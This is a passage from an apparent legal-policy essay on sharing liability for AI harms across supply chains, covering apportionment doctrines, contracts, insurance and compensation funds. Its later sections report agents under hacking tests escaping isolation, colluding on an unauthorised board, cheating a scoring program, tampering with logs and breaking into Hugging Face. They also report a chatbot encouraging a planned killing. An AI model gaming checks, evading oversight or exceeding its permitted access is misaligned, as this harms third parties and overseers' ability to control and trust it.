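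The court therefore based liability on sales. If Sindell sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken, each would pay a percentage of her loss equal to its share of the market. A company could avoid liability by proving that it could not have made those pills, as one had already done by showing that it entered the business after Sindell was born. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly as much harm as its own pills had caused. Three judges dissented because a company might have to pay even if it had probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury.

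In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California decided that under market-share liability each company owes only its own share of the damages, rather than being jointly liable for all of them. If the companies in court had sold 90% of a drug, a woman who had lost $1,000,000 because of it would recover $900,000. The court refused to increase their shares to cover the remaining $100,000, since they would then be paying for harm caused by other companies' pills.

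This rule would not help in the clinic example, where everyone knows which firms were involved. It might help someone who finds a harmful fake image and can't tell which image generator made it. But image generators differ from one another, unlike the DES pills. Suppose one generator makes 80% of all images and another makes 20%, but the smaller one is ten times as likely to produce a harmful image. The smaller one would then produce 20 harmful images for every 8 from the larger one. It would be responsible for about 71% of the harmful images but, based on its market share, would pay only 20% of the damages. A court would need to know how often each generator produces harmful images as well as its market share.

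### The clean-up model

Hilbert suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste. In his description, each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise, but the actual law is harsher. According to *Superfund Liability*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, any one party may have to pay for an entire clean-up when nobody can separate the harm that each party caused. The agency also explains that the government only has to show that a company's type of waste was at a site where there was a leak or the threat of one, not that the company's own waste leaked.

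A company that wants to pay less must prove that there is a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. The US Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009) is the leading example. A pesticide distributor in Arvin, California, had let chemicals seep into the ground for years and was insolvent by 1989. Two railway companies owned part of the land. The trial judge calculated their share from three figures:

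- Their land made up 19% of the site.
- The distributor had leased it for 45% of its time in business.
- The two chemicals that mattered on their land accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination.

Multiplying 0.19 by 0.45 by 0.66 gives about 6%. The judge raised this by half to allow for error, and the Supreme Court accepted the resulting 9%. By 1998, the state and federal governments had spent more than $8 million, so the railways' share would be about $720,000. Since the distributor was insolvent, most of the rest fell on the public. The Congressional Research Service notes that Superfund has a trust fund for sites where the polluters can't be found or can't pay.

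Evans expected the ruling to make it harder for plaintiffs to recover their costs. But Brady (2014) found in *CERCLA Apportionment Following Burlington Northern* that joint and several liability still thrived in clean-up cases.

A court can measure land, years and chemicals, but it can't divide a stroke between the missing flag and the short staffing. If clean-up law applied to the clinic example, each liable firm would probably owe the whole loss. Hilbert accepts joint and several liability for contributions that nobody can separate, so his proposal would often lead to it. Other AI harms are easier to divide. If an employer used one company's hiring software for two years and another's for the next year, a court could link each rejected applicant to the software that rejected them.

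The Arvin case also shows that a rule holding "all contributors" liable must define who counts as one. Shell had sold the distributor a pesticide and knew that some of it spilled during deliveries. Superfund covers companies that arrange for the disposal of waste, but the majority held that knowing about the spills did not amount to arranging for disposal, so Shell owed nothing. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because Shell had controlled how the deliveries were made. The developer of a general-purpose model could compare itself to Shell, since it knows that some customers will use the model carelessly. Ginsburg's reasoning would apply to a developer that also tells those customers how to install and run the model.

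### Two ways to calculate shares

Under Superfund, a company that has paid more than its share can claim contribution from the others, and the court may divide the costs using whatever factors it considers fair. Judges and juries usually decide the shares by judgment, as the jury did in *Benavides*. Two mathematical methods seem more objective.

Three faults in the clinic example are the flaw in the model, the missing flag and the thin staffing. The harm occurs if the flaw is combined with at least one of the other two.

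In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing what a group of players earns by cooperating. It can be applied here by supposing that the faults occur one at a time, in every possible order, and assigning the harm in each order to the fault that completes it.

| Order of the faults | Fault that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Flaw, flag, staffing | Missing flag |
| Flaw, staffing, flag | Thin staffing |
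| Flag, flaw, staffing | Flaw in the model |
| Flag, staffing, flaw | Flaw in the model |
| Staffing, flaw, flag | Flaw in the model |
| Staffing, flag, flaw | Flaw in the model |

The flaw completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. The missing flag and the thin staffing each complete it in one, so each gets 1/6. The values add up to 1, so a court could use them to divide the damages. If we ignore the data supplier and the patient, the developer would owe about $666,700, and the integrator and the clinic about $166,700 each.

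The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in 2004. It sets a fault's degree of responsibility at 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before removing the fault would prevent the harm.

Correcting the flaw alone would have prevented the harm, so *k* is 0 and the flaw's degree of responsibility is 1. Restoring the flag alone would not have prevented it, because no nurse was free to read the flag. The staffing would also have had to change, so *k* is 1 and the missing flag's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The thin staffing also gets 1/2, because extra nurses would have helped only if the flag had been there.

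These numbers add up to 2, so they are not shares of a bill. They measure how close each fault came to making the difference by itself, while Shapley values measure how much each fault adds on average across all the orders.

Neither method considers what anyone knew or how carefully they behaved, so neither measures blame. The flaw gets the same score whether the developer hid its test results or no test could have found the problem. In the earlier example, the court put the integrator's fault at 40% and the developer's at 30%, perhaps because the integrator had removed a safeguard on purpose. Shapley's method gives the integrator a share only a quarter as large as the developer's.

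The results also depend on how we count the faults. Suppose we count the flaw as two faults that were both necessary, the data supplier's wrong labels and the developer's decision to release the model. The Shapley values would then be 5/12 for the data supplier, 5/12 for the developer, and 1/12 each for the integrator and the clinic. The integrator's value would fall by half even though it had done the same thing.

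Chockler and Halpern distinguished responsibility, in their sense, from blame, and defined the degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations that a person thought possible before acting. Suppose the integrator knew about the flaw and thought it equally likely that the clinic would have enough nurses or too few. With enough nurses, the harm would depend entirely on removing the flag, so the integrator's degree of responsibility would be 1. With too few, it would be 1/2. Its degree of blame is therefore 3/4. This is closer to the ordinary idea of blame, but a court would still have to decide whether the integrator's beliefs about its customers were reasonable.

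### A minor contributor with money

Joint and several liability can be very hard on a firm that did little wrong but can afford to pay. If the patient collected the whole $950,000 from the data supplier, the supplier could recover $300,000 from the developer and $200,000 from the clinic. Unless the court divided the integrator's share, the supplier would bear $450,000, nine times its own share.

Many American states limit this risk with a threshold. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole loss only if it bears more than half of the fault. This rule would protect the data supplier in the clinic example, but nobody there was more than 50% at fault, so the patient would recover only $550,000. High thresholds work badly for long supply chains, because the more firms share the fault, the less likely any of them is to exceed the threshold.

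A threshold of 25% would work better here. The developer would owe the integrator's share as well as its own, a total of $700,000. The clinic and the data supplier would owe only their own shares, and the patient would still receive $950,000. But the developer would bear the whole cost of the integrator's insolvency because its fault was 30% rather than 20%.

Superfund lets the EPA treat a party differently if it contributed only a little waste. The EU directive has no such provision, so the maker of a defective component can owe the victim full compensation, however small its part in the harm.

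Defenders of joint liability reply that even a minor contributor has done something wrong, and that if no firm covers the missing share, the victim must. The court in *Sindell* reasoned that negligent companies should bear the cost of an injury rather than an innocent victim. This is a good reply when the firm's carelessness contributed to the harm, but it would be a poor reason to combine joint liability with the presumption that Custers and colleagues propose, because a firm with only slight control could then owe the whole loss.

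### More lawsuits

Joint liability can also turn one lawsuit into several. The patient might sue only the developer, which would then sue the clinic and the data supplier, perhaps in different countries. But holding each party liable only for its own share can lead to just as many lawsuits, and the victim has to bring them. Custers and colleagues acknowledge that suing ten parties costs much more than suing one, and that their own proposal would need new court procedures to handle this. It seems better to leave the extra disputes to the firms, which have the records and can agree in advance on who will pay.

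However, a right to contribution may be less useful in practice than in principle. Custers and colleagues describe how an airline that has compensated a passenger can sue whoever really caused the harm. Airlines rarely do so, because these suits are expensive and can upset complicated business relationships. A clinic that relies on a developer's model every day might also decide not to sue the developer. It would then bear the developer's share of the compensation as well as its own, and the developer would have less reason to fix the model.

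## The view that contracts, insurance or a common fund should carry the loss

The clinic and the developer could avoid suing each other by agreeing in advance who will pay if the chatbot injures a patient. Some people would leave most of the problem to such agreements. Others would spread the loss more widely, through insurance or a fund that pays victims regardless of who was at fault.

### The case for contracts

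Firms usually know more about their own risks than a judge does, so they may be better at pricing them. Suppose a clinic's chatbot has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 injury, an expected loss of $2,000. The developer could halve that chance by spending another $300 per clinic on testing. If the clinic is liable for injuries, it can offer the developer $600 for the extra testing, and both firms gain. The developer could also agree to cover the clinic's losses, which is called an indemnity, and charge more for the model.

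This only works if the clinic knows the risk. In the clinic example, only the developer had the test results. A clinic that believes the chance of injury is 1 in 50,000 expects to lose $20 a year, so it won't pay $600 to halve the risk.

### What developers' terms provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* still supply its models "as is" and limit each side's liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". The limit applies even to negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement with business customers has a similar cap, with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The January 2026 version appears to keep the cap, according to the summary in *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, an online archive of such documents. ConductAtlas also quotes Google's terms for its Gemini models, which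 limit Google's liability to what the customer paid for them over 12 months or, if Google prefers, to supplying the service again.

If the integrator in the clinic example had paid the developer $20,000 that year, it could recover at most $20,000 of a $1,000,000 loss under such a cap.

The terms also give customers most of the work of preventing harm. Anthropic's customers must decide "where human review is appropriate" and warn their users to check factual claims before relying on them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, describe its services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". They also require users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its information and exercise their own professional judgment. Businesses that use OpenAI's agents are responsible for supervising them.

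A developer can reasonably leave decisions about human review to the customer, since it can't know how many nurses a clinic employs. Telling patients to check the answers is much less useful, since patients usually can't check them.

Developers do accept one of their customers' risks. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to pay if someone sues a business customer for copyright infringement over the model's output, and their liability caps don't apply to this promise. Microsoft, Google and IBM had also offered such protection by the end of 2023, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, though generally not to people using free versions. The protection has exceptions. For example, OpenAI won't pay if the customer disabled its safety features, and Anthropic won't pay if the claim arises from the customer's changes to the output.

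Neither company promises in its standard terms to pay when a customer's chatbot injures someone. But the copyright promises show that developers can take on a customer's risk to win a sale, and the exception for disabled safety features would also work in a promise about injuries. For example, a developer could agree to cover clinics for missed emergencies unless someone had removed the flag.

OpenAI's agreement also contains an indemnity in the other direction. A business that builds an application on OpenAI's models must cover OpenAI's losses if an outsider brings a claim related to that application, and the cap doesn't limit what the business owes. Suppose the developer in the clinic example used the same terms. The patient could win $1,000,000 from the developer, which could then demand all of it from the integrator. The integrator's claim against the developer for the flaw in the model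 would be capped at $20,000 unless it could prove gross negligence. American courts are often reluctant to make one firm pay for another's carelessness unless the contract is very clear about it, so the developer's demand might fail, but a small integrator would still have to pay lawyers to fight it.

### People who never signed

These terms decide only which firm ends up with the loss. They don't bind the patient, who never agreed to them.

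The clinic might ask patients to give up their right to sue before they start a chat. Courts are suspicious of such agreements in medicine because a sick person needs treatment and is in no position to bargain. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release from liability for negligence that a hospital had required a patient to sign as a condition of admission.

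Small clinics and integrators also have little bargaining power. A developer with many thousands of customers would spend more on a lawyer to negotiate with a small clinic than it would earn from that clinic in a year. So it offers everyone the same terms, though a bank or a large hospital group can ask for better ones. Anthropic's terms take effect no later than the customer's first use of the service, and Anthropic can change them on 30 days' notice. Contracts therefore tend to move risk towards the firms with the least bargaining power, whether or not those firms can reduce it.

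### How insurance would price the risk

Insurance is more promising for a small clinic, because the clinic pays a yearly premium instead of risking a loss that could close it. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of owing a patient $1,000,000 in a given year. On average, one clinic will owe that amount each year, so an insurer could cover them all for about $1,000 each, plus its own costs and profit.

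An insurer can also make clinics safer. It might charge more when one nurse watches forty chats, or refuse to insure a chatbot that has no flag. Because it sees claims from many clinics, it may notice before any one clinic does that a model keeps missing strokes.

But this calculation assumes that the injuries happen independently. If all 1,000 clinics use the same model, one bad update could injure fifty patients in a month. The insurer would owe $50 million, or fifty years of premiums. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) gives the similar example of a factory's AI inspection system, in which a single error could let through a run of defective goods and lead to thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have few past losses from which to estimate future ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that AI is changing too fast for the usual statistical methods, and that reliance on a few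 model developers makes it more likely that many customers will suffer losses at once. It still predicts that insurers will be able to offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

### What insurers have done so far

Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default, which the industry calls "silent" cover. A July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was still silent. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

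Many American insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for the industry, published exclusions in 2025 for use from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) is a narrower form that removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. It defines generative AI as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", which includes almost any chatbot.

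*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted insurers' filings for AI exclusions with state regulators. It found none in mid-2025 and 4,078 by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These filings give insurers permission to use an exclusion, so they don't show how many businesses have one in their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests.

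Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at ISO's parent company, argues in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that insurers who couldn't exclude AI might refuse to insure a business at all. That would be a good defence of the exclusions if businesses could easily buy AI cover separately, as they could buy cyber insurance when insurers began excluding hacking losses. Rosanes reports that insurers in the regulated state market offered nothing comparable.

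Some insurers sell AI cover instead. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that CFC has added AI explicitly to its technology, professional and cyber policies. It also cites research by the broker Willis, which found that during 2025 professional liability insurers moved from policies that did not mention AI to policies that either expressly cover it or exclude it completely. Policies that do not mention AI are not always reliable cover. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals had a client with an AI-related loss or claim in the past year, and insurance fully covered only just over half of those losses.

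The clinic could easily find that none of its policies pays. If its general liability policy had the broad ISO exclusion, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the chatbot, even though the clinic's own fault was to employ too few nurses. Cyber insurance doesn't usually cover bodily injury, and technology policies are designed for firms that supply AI, not for those that use it, as Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* explains. Whether the clinic's malpractice policy pays depends on the choice its insurer made in 2025. A rule that makes the deployer liable for the whole loss could therefore leave the patient with a claim against a clinic that is uninsured and can't pay $1,000,000 itself.

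### Making insurance compulsory

Governments could require AI firms to carry insurance, as nearly every American state requires drivers to do. The law would have to specify who must buy cover, how much they must buy, and who checks. It would also have to forbid insurers from excluding AI from the compulsory cover, since otherwise a clinic could obey the law and still be uninsured for harm caused by its AI. Some firms would break the law anyway. In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured drivers, and AI would probably need something similar.

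One policy for the whole chain would work better than a separate policy for each firm. Large construction projects sometimes have a single policy that covers all the contractors. If the integrator had to buy such a policy for the clinic's chatbot, the patient would deal with one insurer, the integrator's bankruptcy would matter much less, and the firms would have less reason to argue about whose fault the harm was.

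Compulsory insurance fails if nobody will sell it. CSIS observes that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is in effect prohibited. If the law required insurance, carrying on that activity without it would be illegal. The largest developers could perhaps set money aside instead of buying a policy, but small integrators could not. To keep them in business, a government might have to insure part of the risk itself.

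### The American vaccine fund

A fund can pay injured people without a lawsuit against anyone who made the product. In the 1980s, lawsuits over vaccine injuries drove several manufacturers out of the American market. Congress feared shortages and created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986. A tax on each dose funds the program. The rate is 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25.

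An injured person files a claim against the government in the Court of Federal Claims, where an official called a special master decides it. A table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot, for example, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. People with injuries outside the table have to prove the cause, which can take years. Successful claimants receive their medical costs and lost earnings, but no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering. The fund also pays the lawyers, often even when the claim fails.

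People must use the program before they can sue a manufacturer. They can reject its decision and go to court, but the US Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they can't sue over a defect in the vaccine's design.

A similar fund for medical chatbots would need its own table. The fund might presume that a chatbot caused the harm if a patient described certain symptoms, the chatbot advised waiting, and a doctor diagnosed a stroke within a day. The patient in the clinic example left out a symptom, so the claim might fall outside the table. The patient would then have to prove that better advice would have prevented the injury. The cause of the injury would also be harder to trace than that of an allergic reaction, because the chatbot only delayed treatment.

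Nobody knows how large the levy should be. If one triage chat in a million led to a $1,000,000 award, the fund would need $1 per chat, but at one in 100 million it would need only a cent.

### The nuclear operators' pool

American nuclear operators pay for accidents in two stages under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator pays towards the rest, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. There are roughly 95 reactors, so this second stage can provide about $15 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond these two amounts, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay victims the remainder.

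Victims sue in the ordinary courts, but after a serious enough accident the operator can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. The insurance also covers anyone else who may be liable, including a company that supplied a faulty part. Insurers have paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and no accident has ever required the second stage.

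This arrangement fits the top of the AI supply chain quite well. A few developers supply models to many firms, so one bad model could cause losses too large for a single insurer. Developers who had to share the cost of one another's disasters would also have a reason to inspect one another's safety work, as nuclear operators began to do after Three Mile Island. However, the arrangement's limit on liability would leave victims or taxpayers to bear the cost of the worst accidents.

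The shared money would add little in the clinic example, because a single loss of $1,000,000 would be too small to draw on it. The patient would benefit mainly from the first stage, a compulsory policy that pays out no matter which firm in the chain was liable.

### Liability, immunity and compensation compared

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three ways to deal with harm caused by AI agents: ordinary liability (the stick), immunity for developers that accept safeguards (the carrot) and compensation without fault (the net). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, published the paper in August 2025.

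Haykel worries that ordinary liability will often fail victims, partly because of how American states treat a victim's own mistakes. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, someone who was even 1% at fault recovers nothing for negligence. Another 33 states bar the claim once the victim's share of the fault reaches about half. The patient who forgot a symptom might lose a negligence claim entirely in Alabama, but lose only 5% of the award in most other places. A no-fault fund would avoid this, and could also help people whose losses are too small to sue over, such as the *Washington Post* reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission.

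Haykel's examples of immunity are the RISE Act and a California bill, SB 813. Under the May 2025 version of SB 813, state-licensed private bodies would audit developers that volunteered, and certified developers would have a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Haykel points out that these bodies would depend on developers for their income and might compete by being lenient, and that an audit could be out of date within weeks. In the clinic example, a good auditor would have seen the test results and refused the certificate, while a lenient one would have given the developer a defence against the patient's claim.

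A more limited version would protect developers only from people who chose to use the system, so bystanders could still sue. This seems fair to a pedestrian, but it would be hard on the patient, who chose to use the chatbot with no idea how well it worked.

Haykel finds three weaknesses in no-fault funds for AI. There isn't enough data to set contributions. If joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid paying for the others, which raises the cost for those that remain. And developers may take less care when a common fund pays for their mistakes. To get more data, Haykel suggests a federal system for reporting incidents, and trial funds for narrow categories of harm, such as unauthorised payments by financial agents.

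### Whether anyone still answers for the harm

The main objection to a common fund is that it pays victims without holding anyone responsible. The special masters who decide vaccine claims ask what caused the injury, not whether a manufacturer was careless. If a chatbot fund worked the same way, the people deciding claims would not need to see the developer's test results. The tax that pays for vaccine compensation depends on how many diseases a dose prevents, not how often it injures someone, so a manufacturer doesn't pay less tax for making a safer product. An AI fund with a flat levy would charge a developer that ignored its test results the same as one that fixed the problem.

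Supporters of a fund usually reply that it doesn't have to replace claims based on fault. Haykel describes two ways of combining them. In American states with no-fault car insurance, drivers' own insurers pay for ordinary injuries, but people with severe injuries can still sue. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays when those responsible for a spill can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money from them.

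The oil spill model suits an AI supply chain better. A fund that handled every claim about medical chatbots would notice if forty of them involved the same model, and it could afford a long lawsuit against the developer, which few patients can. It would need the legal power to demand documents, and staff willing to use that power. If it routinely settled for small sums to avoid trouble, the objection would be right.

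If such a fund paid the patient the full $1,000,000 within a few months, it could then seek repayment from the firms at fault. If the integrator was bankrupt and each of the other firms owed only its own share, the fund would recover the same $550,000 that the patient could have collected alone. Everyone who paid the levy, rather than the patient, would bear the remaining $450,000.

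## Does an AI agent acting outside its instructions break the chain of responsibility?

A compensation fund can recover money only from firms that are legally liable, and firms now have a new argument for denying liability when AI is involved. Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent sometimes does something that nobody asked for or that its instructions forbade. The developer and the user can then each argue that the agent, rather than they, caused the harm.

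### A stranger's act or a risk that people created

The argument that an agent's unexpected act breaks the chain of responsibility is based on a legal rule about people. If you leave a ladder in your garden and a burglar uses it to rob your neighbour, you normally don't have to compensate your neighbour, because the burglar's decision came between your carelessness and the loss. Lawyers call the burglar's decision a superseding cause. An agent's unexpected act looks similar, since nobody in the supply chain chose it.

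But the rule has an old exception for acts that the defendant should have guarded against. In *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven boys from a youth prison who had been taken to work on an English island escaped and damaged a yacht after their guards went to bed. The boys acted deliberately and against orders, yet the House of Lords held that the guards could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because the guards were there to prevent this kind of escape. A company that is supposed to contain an AI agent is in much the same position as the guards.

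An employer can be liable for harm an employee causes while disobeying instructions. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had ordered its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival anyway and caused an accident. The company had to pay because he was still trying to do his job, though in a forbidden way. If he had used the bus to rob a bank, the company would probably not have been liable. English law doesn't treat an AI agent as an employee, but the same distinction is useful. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task is more like the driver in *Limpus* than like one who uses the bus for a robbery.

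So Hilbert is right that human choices still lie behind what an agent does when it acts outside its instructions. But a defendant can accept this and still deny liability, because a court will also ask what the people who made those choices should have foreseen.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

In negligence, the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The workmen's employer was liable because it was foreseeable that a child would burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

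The rule also protects some defendants. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly let oil leak into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding set the oil alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. The judges accepted that the ship's engineers could not have known that this oil would burn on water. The ship's operators were therefore not liable for the fire, even though they could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf.

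*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) applies this rule to agents. Companies have already published reports of incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions, so anyone who deploys an agent now knows, or should know, that this can happen. The paper argues that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and can't be an excuse. It concludes that a responsible director would not approve such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to withdraw it.

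This is convincing for the kinds of harm that agents have already caused, but not for everything an agent might do. A description of the risk has to be narrow enough for a company to know what to guard against, such as "An agent that we are testing on hacking tasks may attack a computer outside the test." "An agent may do something unexpected" is too broad, for the same reason that Hilbert's categories of output can be. If an agent caused a kind of harm that nobody had reason to consider, its developer could fairly compare itself to the operators of the leaking ship.

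A negligence claim also requires more than foreseeability. American courts often refuse compensation for financial losses when the defendant's carelessness injured nobody and damaged no property. A company that spends a month investigating a break-in by somebody else's AI agent might therefore recover little, even if the break-in was easy to foresee.

### Crimes that require intent

Criminal law has more difficulty with agents, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. If an engineer tells an agent to solve a test problem and the agent breaks into another company's computers, the engineer did not intend the break-in, and the agent is not a person whose intentions the law recognises. Victims who sue under the Act must also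 prove a violation, so the problem affects compensation as well as punishment.

Under an old rule, people are guilty of crimes they commit through someone who doesn't know what is going on. For example, a thief who sends a child to fetch someone else's bag is guilty of theft, although the child is not. This rule works when a criminal uses an AI agent on purpose, but it doesn't help when the person who started the agent wanted something lawful. Suppose a user asks an agent to find cheap concert tickets, and the agent obtains some by fraud and hires a courier to collect them. The user and the courier are both innocent, so there may be nobody to convict.

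Krook discusses a case in which a chatbot encouraged a crime in a way that might have made a human an accomplice. Jaswant Singh Chail told an AI companion that he planned to kill the Queen. It replied that this was "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. He was later caught with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. An English court has treated the words "oh goody" as enough encouragement to make a person guilty. But an accomplice must also intend to encourage the crime, and neither the chatbot nor its makers met that condition.

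Krook would fill this gap partly with strict criminal liability. A user would be guilty if an agent committed a type of crime commonly known to be a risk of using agents, and developers would face strict offences for harm to the public. That seems too harsh on someone who gave a lawful instruction and took sensible precautions. Making people pay for damage without proof of fault is easier to justify than giving them a criminal record without it. Recklessness, which Krook also considers, is a better basis for criminal liability. It would cover a user who knew that an agent was likely to break the law and ran it anyway.

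### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, in computing environments that were supposed to be isolated. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The best public account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR published their report on 26 August.

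In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) describes about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, that communicated between 7 and 13 July through a message board OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours, they had found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

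The agents apparently acted to learn how the scoring program worked. The evidence for this is imperfect, since the investigators classed 7% of the transcripts they examined as spoofed. If it is right, the agents were still pursuing the task that OpenAI had given them. Their conduct was like the driver obstructing a rival bus in the bus case, rather than like a driver robbing a bank, so it would be odd to treat them as third parties unconnected to OpenAI.

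It is less clear how much of this OpenAI should have expected. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the incident "absolutely wild". If an expert on AI risk was surprised, OpenAI's staff may have been too. But people can be surprised by the scale of an event, or by how it unfolded, and still have had good reason to expect something like it. Anyone who gives hundreds of agents hacking tasks should expect that one may attack the wrong target, even if they would never have guessed that 700 would cooperate.

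### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", not the act of a rogue machine, because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

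The complaint relies on several allegations, none of which anyone has yet proved in court:

- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing that it includes in its public models.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.
- It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.
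- It has since told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta describing the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". How much this number proves depends on when the incidents happened. Incidents before July that OpenAI knew about, or should have noticed, would help show that the attack was foreseeable. Later incidents would help show only that the danger continues. Some of the 80 may also have been minor.

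California is suing under two laws that don't require proof that anyone intended to hack anything. The first covers public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a river or road. Local governments in California have used it successfully against companies that promoted lead paint. Other courts are more cautious, and Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply public nuisance law to the sale of opioid painkillers. The second is California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state says OpenAI misled the public when it promised strict testing and constant monitoring.

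California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It also seeks civil penalties. The complaint's title does not mention damages, so Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to seek compensation.

OpenAI has published technical reports on the incident and says it has strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. That reply could help OpenAI argue that it was no less careful than its competitors. This is relevant to negligence but doesn't settle it, because a whole industry can be careless. The reply could also hurt OpenAI, because a problem that every major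 lab has identified is harder to call unforeseeable.

The case may establish whether a company can blame its agents' autonomy. It will be much less useful for deciding how to divide responsibility along a supply chain, because OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents, built the environment meant to contain them and employed the people meant to watch them. If a bank had been running OpenAI's agents on another company's cloud service, each of the three could have blamed the others. Responsibility would have been even harder to prove if agents from several makers had acted together.

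### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law covers most of a supply chain, including a person who merely uses an agent. But it doesn't make any of these people liable. The plaintiff still has to prove an ordinary claim, such as negligence, and defendants can still present evidence about three things:

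- **Causation:** whether the defendant's conduct actually led to the harm.
- **Foreseeability:** whether a reasonable person would have expected this kind of harm.
- **Comparative fault:** whether other people should bear some or all of the responsibility.

The banned defence can be hard to separate from the second of these. A company may not argue that it isn't responsible because the agent acted by itself, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would act that way. The same facts will often support both arguments. Judges will have to decide whether a defendant is presenting evidence about foreseeability, such as test results and earlier incidents, or only repeating that the agent was autonomous.

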